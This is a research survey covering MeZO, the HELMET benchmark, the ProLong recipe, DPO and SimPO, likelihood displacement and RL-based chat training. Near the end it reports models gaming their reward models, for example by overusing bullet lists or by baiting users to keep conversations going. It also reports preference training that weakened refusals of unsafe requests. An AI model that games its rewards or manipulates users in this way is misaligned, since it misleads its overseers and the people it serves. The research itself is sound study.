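The formula is decades old, but a straightforward implementation doubles the memory, since z is as long as the list of weights. MeZO stores only a seed instead of z. A seed is a number from which a computer generates a sequence of random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The program can therefore recreate z piece by piece for the first nudge, the opposite nudge, the return to the starting point and the final update. Anyone with the original model can also rebuild the fine-tuned one from the first seed and one number per step. For a model with 66 billion parameters, these take up less than 0.1 megabytes, compared with 38 megabytes for LoRA's add-on matrices.

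Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO on 11 tasks with a 13-billion-parameter model. MeZO used a twelfth of the memory that fine-tuning with Adam used. The best of three MeZO versions for each task scored within one point of Adam, or higher, on seven tasks. On some of the others MeZO scored much lower, such as 69.6 against Adam's 83.9 on CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another. The memory comparison leaves out gradient checkpointing, a common technique that saves memory in ordinary training by recomputing intermediate results.

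The drawback is that MeZO took 20,000 steps, against 625 for Adam. Classical theory predicts a far larger gap, because the number of steps should grow with the number of weights. The researchers argue that, after pre-training, the error curves sharply in only a few directions, and that the slowdown depends on how many of those there are. They assumed there were few based on work on other networks, because measuring this on a large language model takes too much computation. Consistent with their explanation, MeZO converged no faster when it trained only LoRA's small matrices than when it trained every weight. They also found that MeZO worked only when the task came with a prompt that made it resemble the text prediction the model had learned in pre-training.

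Researchers disagree about how slow MeZO is in practice. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Malladi and colleagues found that it took half as many chip-hours as Adam, because each step was 7.7 times faster and needed an eighth of the chips. They warned that this result depends heavily on the software. Dang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *FZOO* that a MeZO step often takes longer than an Adam step, and that on RoBERTa-large, which has only 350 million parameters, MeZO converged about 20 times more slowly. Both findings could be true, since a model that small fits on one chip with either method, so MeZO wouldn't reduce the number of chips needed.

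FZOO uses several random nudges per step, each made only of +1s and −1s, which a chip can process together. It also divides the step by the spread of the resulting errors, so it takes larger steps where the error is flat. Dang and colleagues report that it needed a third as many runs through the model as MeZO on average, and an eighteenth as many on RoBERTa-large. Across six tasks with 16 examples per class, it averaged 71.4, against 67.4 for MeZO and 74.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. HiZOO, another successor, uses information about the error's curvature and scored 70.9, but it needs twice MeZO's memory, which loses some of the savings that made MeZO attractive.

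### How HELMET tests long documents

In the usual test of a context window, called needle in a haystack, the tester hides one fact in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to find it. In *HELMET* (2024), a project with researchers at Intel, Yen, Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had a perfect score on this test at every length up to 128K tokens (about 131,000). At 128K, it scored only 14.0 out of 100 at ranking passages by relevance and 2.9 at answering questions with citations. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50.0 and 44.3 on the same two tasks.

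Yen and colleagues ranked 35 models by their needle scores and by their results on realistic tasks. The two rankings correlated at 0.8 or less. A correlation near 0.8 would not be bad for a test this easy to run. The bigger problem is that most models score close to either 100 or 0, so the needle test can reveal a broken context window but can't separate good models from very good ones.

HELMET covers seven kinds of task, at lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. Besides ranking and citation, the tasks are finding items in artificial data, answering questions from retrieved passages, answering questions about a whole book, summarising, and learning a new classification task from many examples. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers used irrelevant passages in the retrieved-passage task that a search engine had returned for the question but that lack the answer. These are much more distracting than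 random text. They also replaced labels such as "location" with numbers in the classification task, so the model has to learn the categories from the examples.

ROUGE, the standard measure for scoring summaries, counts words shared with a reference summary. On long legal documents, it scored the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B above GPT-4o, 24.7 to 23.8. HELMET instead has GPT-4o check which claims in the reference appear in the model's summary, and which of the model's sentences the reference supports. With this method, GPT-4o scored 53.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.8. GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with those of human checkers, which reduces the concern about it judging its own summaries.

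Across 59 models, performance on one kind of task was often a poor predictor of performance on the others, and scores for citation and learning from examples were the least correlated with the rest. Yen and colleagues recommend the questions with retrieved passages to developers who want a single quick check, because these predicted the other results better than the artificial tests did.

### The ProLong recipe

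*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8K to 512K tokens, using part of HELMET as a guide. Llama marks a token's position by rotating some of the model's internal numbers through an angle that grows with the position. The group slowed the rotation so that distant positions would differ less from those the model had already been trained on, and then trained it on long documents.

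The researchers first tested data mixes in short runs of 5 billion tokens. Code, with all of a project's files joined into one document, was the best source for training retrieval but the worst for learning from examples. Books were better for learning from examples, and an equal mix of books and code had the best average. Surprisingly, training on long documents alone made the model worse at handling long documents. The best mix was 60% long documents and 40% short ones. Perplexity kept improving as the share of long documents rose, so a team that relied on it would have chosen the wrong mix. The damage to retrieval appeared only after instruction tuning, and the researchers suspect that a model specialised in long text is a poor starting point for that tuning.

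The choice of short text also mattered. Using only FineWeb-Edu text lowered the average score on ordinary short-context tests from 66.0 to 63.0, with a large loss in mathematics. A blend of web pages, Wikipedia, mathematics, scientific papers and other sources lowered it only to 65.5.

The final data mix was 30% code, 30% books, 3% textbooks and 37% short text. The model trained on 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64K, then on 20 billion more in sequences of up to 512K. Training on the longer sequences improved results even on 64K documents. Gao and colleagues suggest that long documents contain more distant connections to learn from. Eight documents of 64,000 tokens together contain 32,000 pairs of tokens that are 60,000 apart, while a single document of 512,000 tokens contains 452,000.

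The two stages took about 14,400 H100 hours in total, equivalent to two days on all 300 chips of Princeton's cluster. The resulting model, ProLong, averaged 49.4 on HELMET at 128K tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained on 20 times as much long-context data, averaged 46.5, and GPT-4o averaged 64.8. ProLong scored higher than Llama in every category except citation, where both did very badly.

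The group had tuned its recipe on some of the same tests, so an outside check is useful. In NoCha, a benchmark from other researchers, a model receives a recent novel and two contradictory claims about it, and must judge both correctly. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. ProLong scored 28.4% on the shortest books, where it was the only model of its size to beat guessing, and 20.3% on those over 180K tokens. It also beat its rivals on the longest books, but a score below the guessing rate is hardly evidence that it understood them.

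Gao and colleagues used only short conversations for ProLong's instruction tuning, and adding even 1% of artificial long examples lowered their average from 55.7 to 54.1. This finding has not held up everywhere. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models that also handle images and sound, reports the opposite. After instruction tuning on sequences of up to 16K tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tests, fell from 54.8 to 8.3 at 262K tokens. The team added a separate stage with long examples to repair it. Gao and colleagues had suggested that long examples might be necessary when a lab uses far more instruction data than their one billion tokens, as Apertus did. Short conversations are probably enough for a light round of instruction tuning, which is what most universities can afford.

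### Who uses HELMET and ProLong

Ai2's Olmo 3 team used HELMET but developed its own training recipe. *Olmo 3* cites ProLong as an example of needing little data, but its models trained on 34% long and 66% short text, nearly the reverse of ProLong's mix. In an early trial, a mix with 66% long text lowered scores on short-text tests by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the mix the team chose. Its long documents were mostly scientific papers, which worked better for the team than other groups' recipes.

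The team tuned its models on RULER and saved HELMET for a final test. The table shows the results for the larger models at 65K tokens.

| Model | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 88.8 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.7 | 41.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 79.7 | 43.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 60.3 | 35.7 |

Mistral's model leads on RULER but scores more than five points below Google's Gemma on HELMET. Olmo 3 trails Mistral's model by nine points on RULER but almost matches it on HELMET. These differences support Yen's argument that artificial tests are a poor guide for choosing between good models, although the same model scores worst on both tests.

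Other model builders have used HELMET. *Instella* (2025) reports that a long-context model with 3 billion parameters beat several open rivals on most HELMET tasks. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) adds versions of some tasks in Indian languages. Its base model's score for finding items fell from 95.9 at 8K tokens to 14.0 at 128K, while its score for learning from examples rose from 59.2 to 81.7, so a single average can mislead.

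Researchers who use HELMET often change it. *WavePrune* (2026) found GPT-4o too expensive as a judge, so it dropped the summaries and went back to ROUGE for one of the book tasks. It also reports that HELMET's limit on answer length cut models off in two of the retrieval tasks and made the scores unstable. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses HELMET's tasks for training as well as testing, and notes that each task has few examples.

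*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how a model's design affects its ability to handle longer text, challenges HELMET's premise most directly. It found that HELMET, RULER and a version of perplexity restricted to words that depend on distant text correlated closely. But the models were weak and early in pre-training, and the researchers left out the tasks with long answers, which are among the tasks where HELMET differs most from the artificial tests. For early experiments on small models, where Chen thinks academics should work, the tests that take less compute may be good enough.

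## Training on human preferences and its side effects

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. Preference optimization, which often comes next, trains it on pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. SimPO is the best-known method of this kind from Chen's group. The group has also studied the damage that post-training can do.

### DPO and its frozen reference model

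The older approach first trains a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since it might otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on the pairs directly. It relies on some algebra. For a model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty, the reward of a response y must equal

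$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \text{a constant}$$

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives the response, π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training (the reference model), and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels in a comparison of two. DPO puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, which QuRating also uses. For a preferred response w and a worse one l, the loss is

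$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

DPO therefore measures change relative to the frozen copy. Suppose the copy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the worse response −10, and both are ten tokens long. If training moves these to −18 and −12, both have moved the right way, but the model is still about 400 times as likely to write the worse response. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that a DPO model gave the worse response a higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs it ranked correctly by DPO's own measure.

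### How SimPO works

SimPO uses that average as the reward, so it needs no frozen copy. It also asks the better response to win by a set margin γ:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|w|}\log \pi(w) - \frac{\beta}{|l|}\log \pi(l) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |w| and |l| are the lengths of the responses in tokens, and β now only sets the scale.

Suppose a preferred response of 10 tokens has a total log-probability of −12, and a worse one of 4 tokens has −6. The worse response has the higher total only because it is shorter. The averages per token are −1.2 and −1.5, so the preferred response ranks higher on that measure. Multiplying by a β of 2 gives rewards of −2.4 and −3.0, a lead of 0.6. Subtracting a margin of 0.5 leaves 0.1, which gives a loss of about 0.64. Without the margin the loss would be about 0.44, so the margin makes training push harder on a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

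Dropping the frozen copy cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard version of DPO. Meng and colleagues note that DPO could save as much memory by running the frozen copy separately.

### SimPO against DPO

The group compared the methods on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. They tuned each method's settings separately. The table shows win rates, in percent, on two chat tests in which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers against those of a GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

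| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

Most of the benefit came from dividing by length. Without it, the Mistral base model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Removing the margin lowered the base model's score to 16.8, but the instruction-tuned Mistral lost only 1.2 points.

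Both methods improved when the group used a better reward model to label the pairs for the instruction-tuned Llama. With the length correction, SimPO led 53.7 to 48.2 on AlpacaEval 2, a slightly wider margin than before. Without the correction, the two methods tied at 47.5, whereas SimPO had previously led 40.5 to 37.9.

People who used the released Llama models also complained that the models had become worse at other things. Meng and colleagues confirmed this. The model's score had fallen from 78.5 to 57.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 61.7 to 54.9 on MMLU. Training with smaller steps avoided nearly all the damage but reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 38.8. DPO had caused a similar loss in mathematics in the earlier experiments, so the problem isn't specific to SimPO.

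Google's Gemma-2-9b did not show this trade-off. After SimPO training it kept its scores in mathematics and general knowledge, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 51.1 to 72.4. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 55.0, a gap that probably reflects the test more than the model's ability. The results were more modest on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from different models. In September 2024 the SimPO version ranked 25th overall and first among models under 10 billion parameters, while the original ranked 36th. Xia reported in her early 2025 talk that, as of November 2024, the SimPO version was 18 places above the original and still first in its size class. The training used 50,000 pairs and took under two hours on eight H100 chips. She also reported more than 1.2 million downloads in nine months.

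### Who used SimPO and who rejected it

Ai2 ran the most consequential outside test while developing *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe. The team tried several methods on an early version of its model, which averaged 55.7 before preference training. SimPO lowered the average to 51.8 or 52.9, depending on the settings, and standard DPO lowered it to 55.2. Only a version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by the response's length improved on the starting model, reaching 57.3, and the team adopted it.

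The comparison included only two runs of SimPO, against six of length-normalized DPO, whose results ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. But SimPO still influenced the recipe. *Tulu 3* credits the length-normalized version of DPO to the SimPO paper, with a footnote explaining that the idea was in the original DPO paper and that Meng and colleagues found settings that worked. In their own tests, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of the Mistral base model from 15.1 to 21.0 but lowered that of the instruction-tuned model from 26.8 to 21.7. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows Ai2's recommendation and uses length-normalized DPO on eight open models.

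A later comparison was more favorable to SimPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which concerns training on responses from weak models, SimPO raised a Tülu model's average score from 57.2 to 62.4, and DPO raised it to 63.4. About 70% of that one-point gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO had beaten DPO in the original experiments. In the experiments for *SimPER* (2025), a method with no settings to tune, SimPO's average rank over ten tests on Mistral-7B was 3.8, ahead of DPO at 4.7 but behind another method, KTO, at 2.5. Neither SimPO nor DPO seems reliably better across models, data and tests.

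*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) uses SimPO because of how it handles long responses. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) uses it to avoid the overhead of a reference model, but reports that the trained model sometimes strayed from its instructions until the researchers added an ordinary imitation loss. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) starts from a Llama model that the SimPO team had instruction-tuned, and compares its new method with SimPO.

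SimPO was introduced without a derivation like DPO's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) supplied one by replacing the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for varied responses. The same algebra then gives a reward of β log π(y) plus a constant, which is SimPO without the length division and the margin, both of which remain practical additions.

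They then tested this bonus in online training, where the model writes new responses as it learns, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that summarised posts. At a learning rate where the usual penalty kept training stable, all three overoptimised, raising the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. Lowering the learning rate stabilised two of them, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point. The 1-billion-parameter model did equally well without the bonus. These were single runs, and they don't show that SimPO fails. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed set of pairs and its margin partly make up for the missing reference model.

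In 2026 SimPO seems to serve mainly as a standard comparison and a test case. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of three losses for studying how preference training breaks models. SimPO's emphasis on length has spread further than the full method, through recipes that kept DPO's reference model.

### How preference training can weaken refusals

The DPO and SimPO losses depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so the loss can improve while both responses become less likely. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of the other falls from 0.3 to 0.03. The preferred response goes from twice as likely as the other to ten times as likely, but a total probability of 0.57 has shifted to responses outside the pair.

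Razin, Malladi, Adithya Bhaskar, Chen, Arora and Boris Hanin, all at Princeton, call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They first studied it with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small Ai2 model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

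In their explanation, a model holds a list of numbers for each token. A training step changes a token's score roughly in proportion to the dot product of its list with the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. In a toy example, the preferred token "No" is (2, −3), the rejected token "Never" is (1, −4), and "Yes" is (1, 3), where the second number represents agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). The dot products are −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and 4 for "Yes", so "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. This happens because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share.

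For longer responses, the researchers add up the model's internal values h over all the tokens of each response and compute a similarity score, CHES:

$$\Big\langle \sum h^{+},\ \sum h^{-} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum h^{+} \Big\|^{2}$$

The plus sign marks the preferred response and the minus sign the other. If the sums are (2, 1) and (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If the second sum is instead (−1, 1), the score is −1 − 5 = −6. A higher score should mean more displacement. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by damage. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the damage.

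The effect matters most for safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models write two responses to each unsafe request in a set, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. Gemma-2B's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and some of that probability went to compliance.

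Their remedy is to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation loss did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback, though less so here because the models had written the responses themselves. Razin and colleagues also think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where preference training has worked well.

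Li and colleagues found a more extreme failure. They used a loss close to SimPO's, but without the margin and mostly with four ranked responses instead of two. Of 17 base models, 14 collapsed into repeating one token or forms of one word. A Llama 2 model picked the best of four unseen responses 99.5% of the time, but almost everything it wrote was "textt" repeated. Training had shifted the model's internal values by nearly the same amount for good and bad responses, so the shift hardly changed the difference that the loss measures. SimPO itself made Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 collapse when training started from base models and ran for more than twice the official length. It caused no collapse with the official recipe on an instruction-tuned model, which is how people normally use it.

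Fine-tuning data without preference labels can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the data looks harmless. Members of the group used LESS to show this, as Xia described in her talk.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Howard Chen, Razin and colleagues including Narasimhan and Danqi Chen, compared two ways of teaching the new task. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The other was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and learns from how each scores against the group's average. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), MMLU and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For each task, the team also measured the average drop in performance on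 the other two, as well as on a mathematics test and two safety tests.

The table gives the changes in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
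| Qwen-2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Imitation taught precise instruction following better, but it always cost more elsewhere. Smaller training steps reduced the forgetting and the learning together.

The researchers attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates with its current weights. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model had little effect, except for Llama on IFEval. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's comparison to the group average usually learned less but forgot roughly as little.

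They use bell curves to illustrate why. If a single curve represents the model's old knowledge, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than imitation, because it moves the whole curve to the new task. If the model has two curves, reinforcement learning can move the spare one and leave the old one almost untouched, while imitation takes probability from the old curve to cover the new answers. A real model presumably resembles the second case, but this is an intuition rather than a proof.

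A lab may not need full reinforcement learning to limit forgetting. Training a model to imitate correct answers it had written before training still caused forgetting. When the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each training pass, it matched or beat ordinary imitation on the target task with little or no forgetting. The team tested this on two tasks with two Qwen models, neither larger than 7 billion parameters. Two other groups reported at about the same time that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, though one attributed this to how GRPO compares answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a subsection on the Princeton paper.

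### Thinking before chatting

Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that this skill carries over poorly to requests such as planning meals or outlining an essay. Their method, RLMT, also has the model think before it answers, but scores its answers with a reward model trained on human preferences.

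They made 40 training runs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In most, the model first imitated about 6,000 examples of thinking and answering from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then practised on 7,500 requests from real users. For every thinking model, they trained another with the same set-up but no thinking, so comparing the two is a good way to isolate the effect of thinking.

With GRPO, thinking raised the average over three chat tests by 3.3 to 8.2 points. The best model, based on the instruction-tuned Llama, rose from 35.8 to 44.0. It beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 (58.7 to 56.5) and WildBench (50.4 to 46.2) but scored only 22.9 on the newer version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o scored 32.1. Human judges also preferred a thinking Llama to its non-thinking counterpart. Thinking sometimes lowered scores on general knowledge, and one Qwen model scored 67.3 with it and 72.8 without.

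The method also worked on base models that had not been trained on examples of thinking. The Llama version averaged 15.6 on chat, against 10.1 for Meta's instruction-tuned model, which Meta had post-trained on more than 25 million examples. Meta's model was slightly ahead overall across the seven tests.

The results depend heavily on the reward model. Replacing it with ArmoRM, which the SimPO team had used to label the data for its best models, cut a thinking Llama model's average chat score from 35.4 to 14.8, while a newer reward model raised it to 39.0. Models trained without thinking exploited the reward by overusing surface features such as bullet lists, while thinking models used subtler tricks, such as baiting the user to keep the conversation going.
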